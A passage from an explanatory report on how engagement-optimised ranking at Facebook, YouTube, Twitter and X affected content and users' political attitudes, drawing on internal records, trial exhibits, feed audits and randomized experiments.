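Early tests showed that reducing this term for civic and health information also reduced the spread of false content, though Hagey and Horwitz give no figure for the effect. Facebook made the change for those two categories in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led the work, then asked Zuckerberg about extending it to other content. In an April 2020 memo, she told colleagues that he was open to a test but did not think the company could "go broad". She added, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff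 with MSI impact."

This is clear evidence that a target determined whether a change launched. The company had found a way to reduce a side effect and applied it where the risk seemed greatest. Elsewhere, it ruled the change out if it caused any material loss in the metric. In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. Backstrom explained that for sensitive subjects such as politics, the downsides of engagement-based metrics outweighed the benefits.

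By September 2020 Facebook had also cut the points for an angry reaction from 5 to 1.5, and it planned to cut them to zero from about October. Staff had asked the communications department whether zero or 0.5 would be easier to defend in public. Public relations concerns therefore influenced the final number, although staff had also found by then that angry reactions were associated with poor content.

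### Friends' posts and time spent since 2018

The new target did not bring back a feed full of friends' posts. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) rejected the government's monopoly case against Meta, Facebook's parent company, and found that Americans spend only 17% of their time on Facebook viewing friends' content. The judge attributed this to several causes, including better mobile networks, competition from TikTok and a decline in public posting.

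The opinion also describes two of Meta's experiments. Facebook showed some users 20% more content from friends and others 20% less, and the time either group spent barely changed. Instagram withheld Reels, its short recommended videos, from a control group. Users who had Reels spent 48% more time on the app and were about 5% less likely to stop using it. The judge concluded that users want these videos more than additional posts from friends, whatever they say in surveys. The lower drop-out rate is better evidence for that conclusion than the extra time, because in Kleinberg and colleagues' model longer sessions can also come from weaker self-control.

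Witnesses and courts describe Meta's present target differently. The judge in the monopoly case wrote that Meta aims to maximise the time users spend on its apps. Zuckerberg's testimony that teams no longer have time goals could still be accurate, because a company can want more time without setting a target for any team. In the Los Angeles trial, however, the plaintiff's lawyer produced internal "milestones" in which daily Instagram use rises from 40 minutes per user in 2023 to 46 by 2026. Daily Journal's *Zuckerberg defends Instagram policies in first bellwether social media addiction trial* reports that Zuckerberg disputed the lawyer's account of them. In August 2026 Instagram's top data scientist told a Tennessee jury that the company aims for more "sessions" by teenagers rather than more time, but admitted that the time they spend had been rising, according to Law360's *Instagram Wants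 Teen 'Sessions,' Not Time, Tenn. Jury Told*.

### YouTube's move from views to watch time

Until 2012 YouTube chose its suggested videos to attract views, which rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails. That year it told video makers, in *Why We Focus on Watch Time*, that it would favour videos people watched over ones they clicked on and abandoned. It later made the same change to search. The new target covered the whole visit, so a suggested video earned credit for its own watch time and for the viewing that followed.

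The company reasoned that people who watch more are happier with what they have found. It also openly gave a commercial reason. Viewers were watching over 4 billion hours of YouTube a month, but the average household still watched several hours of television a day, and more viewing would bring in more revenue.

The immediate results fit the purpose of the change. Cristos Goodrow, a vice president of engineering at YouTube, wrote in *On YouTube's Recommendation System* (2021) that views immediately fell by 20%. Watch time rose immediately, according to the 2012 announcement. YouTube later said watch time had kept growing by 50% a year, according to Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy*. This longer trend is weaker evidence of the new ranking's effect, because there is no comparison group and people were watching more online video in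 general.

*YouTube executive pressed about 1-billion-hour watch time goal at Calif. trial* (Dinzeo, 2026) reports that in 2013 YouTube set a goal of a billion hours of watch time a day by the end of 2016. That was roughly seven times the daily figure it had announced in 2012. Fortune (2019) reported that YouTube used its corporate metrics for most business and technical decisions, including staff pay. Critics inside and outside the company said that watch time had rewarded outlandish and offensive videos, while a spokeswoman said the 2012 change to watch time was meant to reduce clickbait.

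### YouTube's satisfaction surveys

YouTube later accepted that watch time was an incomplete measure. Goodrow wrote that he sometimes stayed up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language, and that the company didn't want viewers to regret what they watched. It began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and it counts only time spent on videos rated four or five stars as "valued watchtime". If someone gives five stars to a 20-minute cooking lesson and three to a 40-minute talk show, the visit adds 60 minutes of watch time but only 20 minutes of valued watch time.

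Most people don't fill in a survey for most videos, so YouTube trained a model to predict their answers. YouTube checks the predictions against real answers that it kept out of the training. This tests the model only on people who answer surveys, and those who never answer may have different tastes.

Goodrow does not say how much weight the predicted ratings carry. He says the system has no set formula and that the importance of each signal varies from one viewer to another. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how often satisfaction overrides watch time. The Mozilla Foundation, which campaigns on internet policy, has argued that YouTube still puts engagement ahead of well-being.

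Satisfaction also doesn't measure accuracy, because a viewer may be delighted with a false video. Arab News raised this concern in an early report on the surveys, and Goodrow agrees that someone may be very satisfied by a claim that the Earth is flat. For news and information, YouTube therefore has human evaluators judge the quality of videos, trains a model on their judgements, and demotes what it calls borderline content even if viewers like it. After YouTube began doing this in 2019, Americans spent 70% less time watching borderline videos recommended to them from channels they did not subscribe to.

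Judging by the 70% figure, the demotion had a large effect, but the earlier ranking had generated more than three times as much viewing of borderline videos. Goodrow argues that these videos are no more engaging than others on average, and that they lose YouTube money because many advertisers avoid them. YouTube decides which videos count as borderline, so the 70% figure depends on its own classification.

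### YouTube exhibits from the 2026 trial

In February 2026 a plaintiff's lawyer questioned Goodrow about the billion-hour goal before the jury in Los Angeles. Goodrow replied that YouTube "is not designed to maximize time" and aims to give people the most value, as Channels TV's *YouTube Exec Says Goal Was Viewer Value Not Addiction* (2026) reports. He also pointed to YouTube's viewing timers and break reminders. In March the jury found both YouTube and Meta liable.

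*YouTube* (2026), a selection of unsealed exhibits by the campaign group Tech Oversight, includes a 2019 strategy paper. Staff from search, recommendations and other teams wrote in it that driving more frequent daily use was "not well aligned" with efforts to improve digital well-being. Tech Oversight calls this an admission that the two are fundamentally incompatible and says the company chose usage over health. The quoted words are milder than that and record no decision, but they show that people working on recommendations saw a conflict between a usage goal and users' interests, which the company had left out of its reasoning in 2012.

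In a draft from August 2024, YouTube's managers for young users named two main problems for teenagers' well-being: low-quality recommendations that can make unhealthy beliefs or behaviour seem normal, and long, unintended use that takes time from friends or sleep. YouTube had been using satisfaction surveys for years by then, so the surveys had not solved the problem of regretted time, at least for teenagers.

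The most quotable exhibit is weak evidence about ranking. In June 2012, a few months after the first watch-time change, an employee wrote that the "goal is not viewership, it's viewer addiction". A YouTube executive accepted that the message was genuine but said it concerned a separate app for making videos, according to Creator Handbook's *Leaked YouTube docs reveal internal talk of viewer addiction*. Tech Oversight's label for the exhibit supports his account, describing the document as review notes for an iOS Creator app.

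### The strengths and limits of internal records

Internal records are most reliable on what a company measured and decided. Stepanov's memo records a proposal, the chief executive's answer and the condition for a launch, and was written for colleagues who needed an accurate account. The table of points is similarly reliable because staff wrote it for their own use. A company can also compare very large groups of users in its tests, so Facebook's finding that MSI raised daily use is better evidence than an outsider could easily produce.

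Such tests seldom measure effects on society. Facebook's researchers found angrier comments, more negative party posts and a link between reshares and misinformation, but the published documents include no measure of whether voters came to dislike their opponents more. Stone denied that the ranking caused the world's divisions, but staff had made the narrower claim that it encouraged publishers and parties to post more divisive material.

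It is also hard to know how typical a published document is, because whistleblowers, journalists and lawyers choose what to release and which lines to quote. When four American states took Meta to trial in Oakland in 2026, both sides cited the same internal survey. According to The Next Web's *'The young ones are the best ones'*, the states stressed that one in five teenagers felt worse after using the apps, while Meta stressed that 41% felt positively. Responding for Facebook to an earlier leak, Raychoudhury (2021) wrote in *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram* that staff had written the research for colleagues who understood its limitations. This warning is fair for a single slide but weaker for a series of memos from different teams that reach similar conclusions.

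Companies also select evidence. Goodrow reports that demoting salacious and tabloid videos raised watch time by 0.5% over two and a half months, but he leaves out the early fall in watch time that Cunningham and colleagues describe in what appears to be the same test. The omission makes the decision look easier than it would have seemed to the people running the test three weeks in.

A document's existence doesn't prove that senior managers read it. In August 2026 a federal magistrate judge ordered Meta to produce data on who had edited and viewed dozens of trial exhibits, as Law360's *Meta Must Produce Collaborator Metadata In Addiction Suits* reports. Other discussions have left no record. James Beser, who runs YouTube's products for children and teenagers, testified in 2025 that his team kept its chat history switched off because, he said, junior staff had been going back to old messages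 and taking them out of context.

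## Audits of what engagement-ranked feeds show

Researchers outside a company cannot see its internal tests, but they can collect the posts that its feed shows to real users. An algorithmic audit compares those posts with a baseline, such as a chronological feed for the same people. Because both feeds depend on which accounts a person follows, the comparison helps separate the ranking's effect from the user's choices. Two detailed audits cover Twitter in 2023 and X in 2024.

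### How the Twitter audit worked

Milli and colleagues compared ranked and chronological feeds in February 2023, with American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. A browser extension copied each person's ranked posts while an overlay hid the page, and the researchers requested the chronological posts at the same time. They left out advertisements and private posts. On average, between two and three of the ten posts from each feed appeared in both.

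Participants then rated the posts from both feeds in random order. For each post, they said which emotions the author was expressing, how the post made them feel, and whether they wanted to see posts like it. For political posts, they also rated how far left or right the post leaned, whether it was hostile to the other side, and whether it changed how they felt about people on the left and right. The 806 participants could each take part up to four times and completed 1,730 surveys in total.

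The team preregistered the study, publishing its hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting the data. Preregistration makes it harder to report only the striking results out of many. The study tested 26 outcomes, and every result that passed the usual 5% threshold also passed a stricter test that adjusts for the number of comparisons. The researchers departed from their plan in some ways. For example, they stopped at about 1,700 pairs of feeds instead of 2,000 because they ran out of money, which gives no obvious reason to expect bias.

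### What Twitter's ranking selected

The ranked feed was angrier and more partisan. These percentages come from Milli and colleagues' supplementary data.

| Share of posts | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| All posts: author expresses some anger | 18% | 26% |
| Political posts: author expresses some anger | 52% | 62% |
| Political posts: far left or far right | 12% | 18% |
| Political posts: hostile to the other side | 37% | 44% |

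Anger rose by 0.47 standard deviations (SD) across all posts and by 0.75 SD among political posts. Partisanship and hostility each rose by 0.24 SD. Most posts are not political, so hostile posts rose from 8.5% of the feed to 11.6%, or about three more in every hundred. Authors' sadness and anxiety also rose, by 0.22 and 0.23 SD, while their happiness did not detectably change.

The posts also affected readers, at least while they were taking the survey, raising their anger by 0.27 SD and their happiness by 0.12 SD. The researchers had expected less anger, reasoning that a company would choose a ranking that leaves people in a good mood and likely to return. Participants also felt worse about their political opponents after reading the ranked posts, by 0.17 SD. About 38% of the political posts in the ranked feed had this effect, compared with 34% in the chronological feed.

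Readers may misjudge an author's mood or politics, so the team also asked GPT-4, a language model, the questions about authors and got similar results. The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole, but both left-leaning and right-leaning participants felt worse about the other side.

The audit measured the whole ranking system, not just its engagement target. For instance, 57% of posts in the ranked feed came from accounts the reader followed, compared with 69% in the chronological feed. Posts by Elon Musk, Twitter's owner, appeared 1,387 times in the ranked feeds and 151 times in the chronological ones, a far bigger increase than for any other account. The news site Platformer had reported that Twitter was artificially boosting his posts, which he denied.

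A chronological feed is also biased, because it favours accounts that post often. Reuters appeared 532 times in the chronological feeds and only 14 times in the ranked ones. Part of the difference in tone may therefore come from the ranked feeds replacing news agencies, which write in a flat style, with individuals who don't.

### Whether users wanted the selected posts

Overall, participants liked the ranked posts very slightly more than the chronological ones. They wanted to see 65% of the ranked posts and 63% of the chronological posts, a difference of 0.06 SD. For political posts, they preferred the chronological ones. They wanted to see 56% of the ranked political posts, compared with 60% of the chronological ones, and actively did not want to see 22%, compared with 16%. On the combined scale, the ranked political posts scored 0.18 SD lower.

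Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the ranked feed. Their behaviour therefore favours ranking, even though they prefer the chronological feed when asked about political posts. The revealed-preference argument for engagement is reasonably sound for non-political posts, where ranking must have done slightly better than chronological order to produce the small overall gain.

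### Re-ranking by stated preference

Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed that ranked posts by what users said they wanted. They gave each of a participant's roughly twenty posts a score of 1 if the participant wanted to see posts like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not want it. The ten highest-scoring posts made up the new feed, with ties broken at random.

In a second version, a post hostile to the other political side lost half a point. A hostile post that the user wanted scored 0.5, so it still ranked above a calm post that left the user indifferent. The penalty could therefore change the order only among posts the user had rated equally.

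The table compares each feed with the chronological one, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Twitter's ranking | Stated preference | Stated preference, with hostility penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors | +0.47 | +0.11 | −0.06 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 | +0.04 | −0.17 |
| Hostility to the other side | +0.24 | +0.05 | −0.25 |
| Readers' happiness | +0.12 | +0.44 | +0.49 |
| Readers' feelings about their opponents | −0.17 | −0.10 | +0.05 |

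Ranking by stated preference removed about four-fifths of the hostility that Twitter's ranking had added, almost entirely by showing fewer posts from the reader's opponents and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the opponents barely changed, making up 34% of political posts under Twitter's ranking and 33% under stated preference. Many users apparently object to hostility only when they are its target, so a feed that follows their stated wishes could become an echo chamber, in which people mostly see views they already hold.

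The half-point penalty reduced attacks on the reader's opponents to 17% of political posts and satisfied stated preferences just as well. However, a company that used it would be judging that hostility is bad for public discussion, even when the user is happy to see it, and could no longer say that it was simply giving people what they asked for.

The simulation was not part of the preregistered plan, and it had only about twenty posts per person to choose from, around half of them already selected by Twitter's ranking. Users might welcome polite posts from the other side if the pool contained more of them. The simulation also used people's actual answers about each post, whereas a platform would have to predict most answers from a few surveys. Finding out how people respond when their feed changes requires testing other rankings on live users.

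### Scoring X's posts for human values

Asking people about individual posts is slow. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, instead compared feeds with users' general values. They recruited 715 American users of X in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. A browser extension collected each person's For You feed, which X ranks, and their Following feed, which contains posts from accounts they follow.

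The values come from a scale by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. It has 19 values arranged in a circle, so that neighbouring values go together and opposite ones tend to conflict. They fall into four groups:

- Self-transcendence includes caring for others, equality and protecting nature.
- Conservation includes tradition, security and following rules. The name refers to preserving social order.
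- Self-enhancement includes achievement and power.
- Openness to change includes independence and new experiences.

Posts are difficult to score for these values because people read them differently. In *Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2025), 1,079 people each rated 30 posts. One post made the point that not all disabilities are visible. Everyone who rated it saw concern for others and nobody saw tradition, but they disagreed about whether it expressed humility. Agreement between raters was generally low, and agreement between raters and an off-the-shelf language model was even lower.

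The team therefore trained a language model on the ratings and adjusted its predictions to each person, using a few posts that person had rated. These personalised predictions matched a person's own ratings better than other people's ratings did. The scores estimate what a particular user would see in a post, so they suit a study of whether a feed fits that user.

### Which values X amplified

The main analysis covered only posts from accounts the user followed and measured which of them X was more likely to put in the For You feed. This avoids a weakness of the Twitter audit, where the ranked feed also contained more posts from accounts the user did not follow.

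X favoured posts that expressed conservation values, especially following rules, security and tradition. It gave a smaller boost to posts that expressed openness to change, and it demoted posts that expressed self-enhancement or self-transcendence, including those about caring for others.

Epstein and colleagues then compared the order of a user's own values with the order in which X amplified them. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 if two orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The values in posts from followed accounts had an average correlation of 0.30 with users' own values, so people had mostly chosen accounts that suited them. For the values that X amplified, the correlation was −0.15, which means X had a weak tendency to amplify the values that users ranked lower. A ranking that is supposed to learn what people care about should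 produce a positive correlation.

The mismatch was larger for Democrats, as the table of average correlations with users' own values shows.

| Values compared with the user's own | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values in posts X amplified | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| The same, in a second study | −0.20 | 0.04 |
| Values in posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Values in posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
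| Values in posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

The second study, a preregistered replication, confirmed the gap between the parties but found a slight match between X's ranking and Republicans' values. The claim that the ranking works against users' values is therefore well supported only for Democrats. Participants of both parties thought the ranking suited them better than it did.

### Replies and X's published weights

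The lower half of the table suggests a cause, which is that people like and repost what they agree with but also reply to argue. Stanford University's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* summarises the study as finding that users engage more with content they disagree with. That is too broad, because users' likes and reposts went to posts that matched their values.

Replies made up only 6.8% of the likes, reposts and replies that the researchers recorded, but X weighted them heavily. According to Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*, the 2023 formula gave a predicted like 0.5 points, a predicted repost 1 and a predicted reply 13.5. A reply therefore counted as much as 27 likes, the ratio Epstein and colleagues use. If X's predictions matched the recorded mix of actions, replies would have accounted for between half and two-thirds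 of the points from these three actions.

Other accounts of the 2023 weights differ. CSMaP's *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* reports that a reply was worth twice as many likes, and that a reply the post's author answered was worth 75 reposts. The company revised the file soon after publishing it, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* notes, so the figures may describe different versions, though replies had a large weight in both sets of figures.

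X has since lowered it. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an analysis of the code X published in 2026, finds that a like is worth 0.5 points and a reply 5. A reply to an original post is worth 20 if the reader and the author follow each other. To see how much this matters, suppose a reader has a 2% chance of liking a provocative post and a 3% chance of replying to it, but a 30% chance of liking an agreeable post and a 0.5% chance of replying to it.

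| Weights | Provocative post | Agreeable post |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 (like 0.5, reply 13.5) | 0.415 | 0.218 |
| 2026 (like 0.5, reply 5) | 0.160 | 0.175 |
| 2026, agreeable post is by a mutual follow | 0.160 | 0.250 |

The provocative post ranks well above the other post under the 2023 weights, even though the reader is fifteen times more likely to like the other post. It ranks lower of the two under the 2026 weights.

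The 2026 code also subtracts 234 points multiplied by the chance that the reader will report the post, so a 0.1% chance of a report cancels a 47% chance of a like. But a reader who is annoyed by a post and argues with it, without reporting or hiding it, still raises the predicted score of similar posts.

Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, has supported this explanation. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes him as saying that predicting replies had been the largest source of ragebait, meaning posts that provoke people into reacting. Bier added that a "15x boost" for friends' posts had since cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. The published code shows a fourfold increase, from 5 to 20, so Bier may have meant the 15 added points. X has published no data on the size of the reduction.

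The explanation is plausible, but Epstein and colleagues did not test it by changing the weight on replies. They also had little data on what participants did. They analysed 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, and if 6.8% of those were replies, there were only about 65.

The reason for the party gap is even less clear. High-engagement posts across X tended to express values closer to those of Republicans, so Democrats may have had more to argue with. Epstein told 404 Media that Democrats might also be more inclined to reply to posts they disagree with, but that finding out would take more research.

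### Filter bubbles on Twitter, YouTube and Google Search

The Twitter audit found no sign of a filter bubble, the common worry that personalised feeds hide opposing views. In an earlier version of their paper, Milli and colleagues reported that posts from the reader's political opponents made up 16% of political posts in the ranked feed and 11% in the chronological feed. For left-leaning users, the share rose from 8% in the chronological feed to 16% in the ranked feed, while for right-leaning users it was 21% in both.

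A feed can show people more of the other side and still make them think worse of it, if it picks the posts most likely to start an argument. Increasing exposure to opposing views would not be enough to fix this.

Studies of YouTube reviewed by Milli and colleagues found that people often reached extreme channels through their own subscriptions or links on other websites. Critics had feared that recommendations led viewers there step by step from ordinary videos. One of the studies, by Hosseinmardi and colleagues in 2024, used automated accounts to separate the effect of recommendations from that of viewers' choices. Accounts that followed only the recommendations ended up, on average, with less partisan viewing than the real users whose histories they had copied. In 2023, Robertson and colleagues similarly found that Google Search users chose to engage with more partisan news than the search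 results showed them.

These findings are good evidence against the idea that recommendations alone turn moderate people into extremists. They conflict less with the audits of Twitter and X than they seem to, because they measure something different. An audit can show no drift towards extreme channels even if the system favours angrier mainstream videos. Search results also have to match a query, which leaves less room for ranking by predicted engagement. YouTube has demoted borderline videos since 2019, so an audit of its later recommendations provides little evidence of what optimising for watch time alone had produced.

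The ranking also partly influences which accounts people subscribe to, because they tend to follow accounts that a feed has already shown them. Some of what an audit attributes to the user's choice may therefore come from earlier recommendations.

### Why a different feed does not establish a change in beliefs

An audit can establish that a ranking selects more hostile posts than a baseline does, but not whether those posts change anyone's beliefs. Readers may scroll past them, dismiss them or already agree with them. Milli and colleagues asked people how they felt immediately after each post, and those feelings may fade within minutes. To measure lasting attitudes, researchers have to change what people see and question them weeks later, as Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) did by switching on X's feed algorithm for some users.

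The survey also made people read all ten posts with some care, whereas they might normally notice only two or three. Averaging over all ten could overstate the effect of a feed that people skim, or understate it if they remember only a single infuriating post.

Comparing an engagement-ranked feed with a chronological one may also understate the long-run effects of ranking. If writers have learned that anger brings replies, they will post more of it, and it will appear in both feeds. The chronological feed would then contain more anger than it would have on a platform that had never ranked by engagement.

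## Experiments that switch feed algorithms on or off

Researchers can test how feed ranking affects attitudes by randomly assigning users to a ranked or a chronological feed. The groups are alike at the start, so a later difference in attitudes that is too large to be chance must come from the feed. Academics working with Meta ran the largest such experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election and found no change in political attitudes. An independent experiment on X in 2023 found a change, but only among people who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one.

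### The 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram

In August 2020 Meta put invitations to join its US election studies at the top of American adults' feeds. Iyer (2023) reports in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* that 193,880 Facebook users agreed to take part, or 1.3% of those who saw the invitation. Participants who kept their normal feed spent 73% more time on Facebook each day than the average American user, so the researchers weighted the results to represent users in general. The feed changes lasted from 24 September to 23 December.

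In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave a random group a chronological feed. About 40,000 volunteers took part across two platforms, according to the news report *Social media use falls if algorithm-based feeds removed, study finds* (2023). In *Reshares on Social Media Amplify Political News*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) ran a separate experiment on Facebook that kept the ranking but removed reshared posts. That sample was about 23,000, according to Princeton SPIA (2023), the lead author's school of public affairs.

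The table compares both groups on Facebook with users who kept the normal ranked feed.

| | Chronological feed | Ranked feed without reshares |
|---|---|---|
| Time on Facebook | Fell substantially | Fell by about 5% |
| Political content | Rose | Political news fell substantially |
| Content from untrustworthy sources | Rose by more than two-thirds | Fell |
| Content from like-minded sources (normally 53.7%) | 48.1% | 51.1% |
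| Content from the other political side (normally 20.7%) | 18.7% | 19.7% |
| News knowledge | No detectable change | Fell among participants |
| Affective polarisation | No detectable change | No detectable change |

The chronological feed also cut uncivil content on Facebook by almost half, but its sources were less reliable than the ranked feed's. Removing reshares reduced untrustworthy content, but people learned less news because reshares had also brought them reliable reports.

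People with a chronological feed spent 36% more time on TikTok and 20% more on YouTube. The experiment therefore measured the combined effect of a less engaging Facebook or Instagram and whatever people watched instead.

The samples were large enough to detect a change in affective polarisation of about 0.03 SD, or 0.6 points on the feeling thermometer in the earlier example. That makes a large effect within three months unlikely. A slow effect is harder to exclude. Affective polarisation in the United States rose by about 1.1 SD between 1978 and 2020, an average of less than 0.01 SD every three months. If feeds had caused a rise at that pace, one autumn would have been too short to detect it.

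Other experiments in the same project had similar results. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, researchers cut posts from like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 users and found no measurable effect on eight attitudes. *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026) reports that a cut of about 70% in content from pages, groups and websites that repeatedly published misinformation also had no measurable effect on attitudes. Removing political advertisements for six weeks made no detectable difference either, according to *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*.

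### The dispute over Meta's emergency measures

The comparison group's feed changed during the study because Meta introduced emergency "break-glass" measures after the November election to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) counts 63 such changes, none of which Guess and colleagues had reported. Readers could therefore wrongly conclude that Facebook's ordinary ranking protects people from misinformation.

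In a separate Meta dataset on views of news links, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% between 3 November 2020 and 8 March 2021. In the original experiment, the ranked feed contained 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one.

A rough calculation shows how much the emergency measures could matter. In the experiment, the ranked feed's share of untrustworthy content was about 59% of the chronological feed's share. If the measures had lowered the ranked feed's share by 24% throughout the study, it would otherwise have been about 78% of the chronological feed's share (59 ÷ 0.76). The ranked feed would still have had less untrustworthy content, but the gap would have been 22% instead of 41%.

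The true correction could be larger or smaller, because the emergency period covered only a little over half of the experiment and the two studies defined untrustworthy content differently. The exact timing and effect of most of the 63 changes are also not public.

The criticism is weaker against the finding on polarisation, because attitudes did not detectably change even though the feeds still differed greatly in civility, sources and time spent. A calmer ranked feed would, however, have reduced the contrast between the groups, which could hide an effect.

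In their reply, the original researchers agreed that their results applied only to the ranking Facebook used at the time, but said their overall conclusions stood. Meta said it had been open about the measures, according to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, said that Facebook had announced the measures publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them widely. The journal's editors published an editorial to make the caveat more prominent, according to Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*.

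The dispute also exposed a weakness in experiments that depend on a platform. Academics preregister their plans, but companies do not announce most ranking changes. A company that knows what researchers will measure could improve its feed while the study runs. Bagchi and colleagues raise this possibility but offer no evidence that Meta did so in 2020. Wagner called the studies rigorous, but Iyer also quotes him as saying that Meta "set the agenda" in ways that affected the researchers' independence.

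### The 2023 experiment on X

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* without the company's help. X let users choose between a ranked and a chronological feed, so the team could pay people to use one of them. They recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month through the polling company YouGov. The main sample was the 4,965 people who completed surveys before and after the experiment, about seven weeks apart, between July and September 2023.

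At the start, 76% of participants used the ranked feed, X's default, and 24% used the chronological one. The researchers assigned everyone to one of the two feeds with equal probability, so some people had ranking turned on, some had it turned off, and the rest kept the feed they had. The 2020 experiment on Meta's platforms had tested only turning ranking off.

The table gives the change in percentage points, compared with people who started on the same feed and were told to keep it.

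| Outcome | Chronological to ranked (up to 1,206 users) | Ranked to chronological (up to 3,759 users) |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritises issues important to Republicans, such as inflation, immigration and crime | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Uses X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |

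Switching the algorithm on made opinions more conservative, mainly among Republicans and independents. All four changes in the middle column were statistically significant, and none in the last column were. Neither switching the algorithm on nor switching it off had a detectable effect on party identification or affective polarisation.

The estimates for switching the algorithm on are imprecise. The 95% confidence intervals are 0.7 to 8.7 points for policy priorities and 0.8 to 10.2 points for the Trump investigations, so the true effects may be much smaller than the estimates. The combined index of all the policy and news questions rose by 0.12 standard deviations. This is stronger evidence than any single answer because it doesn't depend on picking out the most striking result.

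Noisy data alone does not explain the lack of an effect from switching the algorithm off. That group was three times as large as the group that switched it on, and the published figures imply that switching off lowered opposition to the Trump investigations by at most about 3.6 points. Switching off is therefore unlikely to fully reverse the 5.5-point effect of switching on.

### Assigned feeds and actual feeds

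These figures are intention-to-treat estimates, which compare people by the feed the researchers assigned to them, whether or not they used it. Leaving out people who ignored their assignment would bias the comparison. For example, those who went back to the ranked feed might be the people most interested in politics, and removing them would leave their group less interested in politics than the other.

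The cost is that non-compliance usually makes the estimate smaller:

**intention-to-treat effect = difference in actual use × effect of using the feed**

In an invented example, 90% of the people assigned to the ranked feed use it, compared with 10% of those assigned to the chronological feed, a difference of 80 percentage points. If the ranked feed changes an answer by 5 points among the people whose use depends on their assignment, the intention-to-treat effect is 0.8 × 5 = 4 points.

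In the X experiment, 85% of participants said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time. Data from a browser extension showed 89% compliance among those who installed it. Gauthier and colleagues also estimated the effect on people who complied, and the results were similar.

### Lasting effects of earlier exposure

Switching X's ranked feed on and switching it off have different effects, and Gauthier and colleagues' favoured explanation is that people keep following the accounts they discover. The ranked feed promotes conservative posts and political activists, so it introduces users to accounts they might not have found themselves. Once users follow an account, its posts also appear in their chronological feed. Switching the ranking off removes X's suggestions, but users still follow the accounts they found through them.

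To check this, the researchers collected the lists of accounts that 2,387 participants followed. Among people who had started on the chronological feed, 11.7% of those assigned to the ranked feed followed conservative accounts, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The share who followed liberal accounts did not change significantly. Switching the ranked feed off had no significant effect on the kinds of accounts people followed.

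The new accounts also changed what people would see without any ranking. After the experiment, the share of posts from conservative accounts in chronological feeds was nine percentage points higher for people who had switched the ranking on. This gap did not exist before the experiment.

This supports the idea of a lasting effect, which could explain why switching off the algorithm did nothing on Facebook, where users had also chosen friends and pages while using a ranked feed. Stanford GSB's *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook's Role in Driving Polarization* quotes a similarly careful view from the Meta studies' research team, that the null results do not show that social media never created polarisation, only that changing it now may not reduce it.

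The evidence has two gaps. The researchers randomly assigned feeds but not followed accounts, so people may have followed conservative accounts because their opinions had already moved. Also, many of the people switched to the ranked feed had probably used it before and turned it off, since Twitter introduced it in 2016 and using the chronological feed required an active choice.

Users who had chosen the chronological feed were older and better educated than those who had chosen the ranked one, and more of them used X for serious news. Adjusting for such differences changed the results little, but the two groups may also differ in traits the survey did not measure, such as a desire for control. An experiment would avoid this problem if it randomly gave new users a ranked or chronological feed from their first day and later switched some of them.

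### Differences between the platforms

X and Facebook also differed in how much political content they showed. About half of the posts that Gauthier and colleagues collected from X were political, whereas political information and news made up only a small fraction of what American adults saw on Facebook in 2020. Reordering posts is less likely to affect political views when few of the posts are about politics. Meta was also trying to make its feeds less inflammatory during its study, while X in 2023 was showing more posts from activists and fewer from news organisations.

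But the null result on Facebook can be explained without these differences. Switching the ranking off had no detectable effect on attitudes on either platform, so the directly comparable tests agree. An effect appeared only when the ranking was switched on, which the 2020 experiments did not test. Switching on Facebook's ranking might have had a similar effect, or none.

The choice of questions may explain some of the remaining difference. Gauthier and colleagues asked about events in the news that summer, and opinions on those events may still have been forming. Affective polarisation and party identification are more stable, and they did not change on X either. A study that measured only those two would have found no political effect from X's ranking.

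### Effects that need everyone's feed to change

All these experiments measure individual-level effects, or what happens to people when researchers change their feeds but not most other users' feeds. A company that changes its ranking for everyone may also change what people choose to post. Milli and colleagues note that the 2020 experiments could not detect such system-level effects. The Polish party that blamed Facebook's 2018 ranking for its turn to negative posts, for example, would have had no reason to post differently when a few thousand Americans received a chronological feed.

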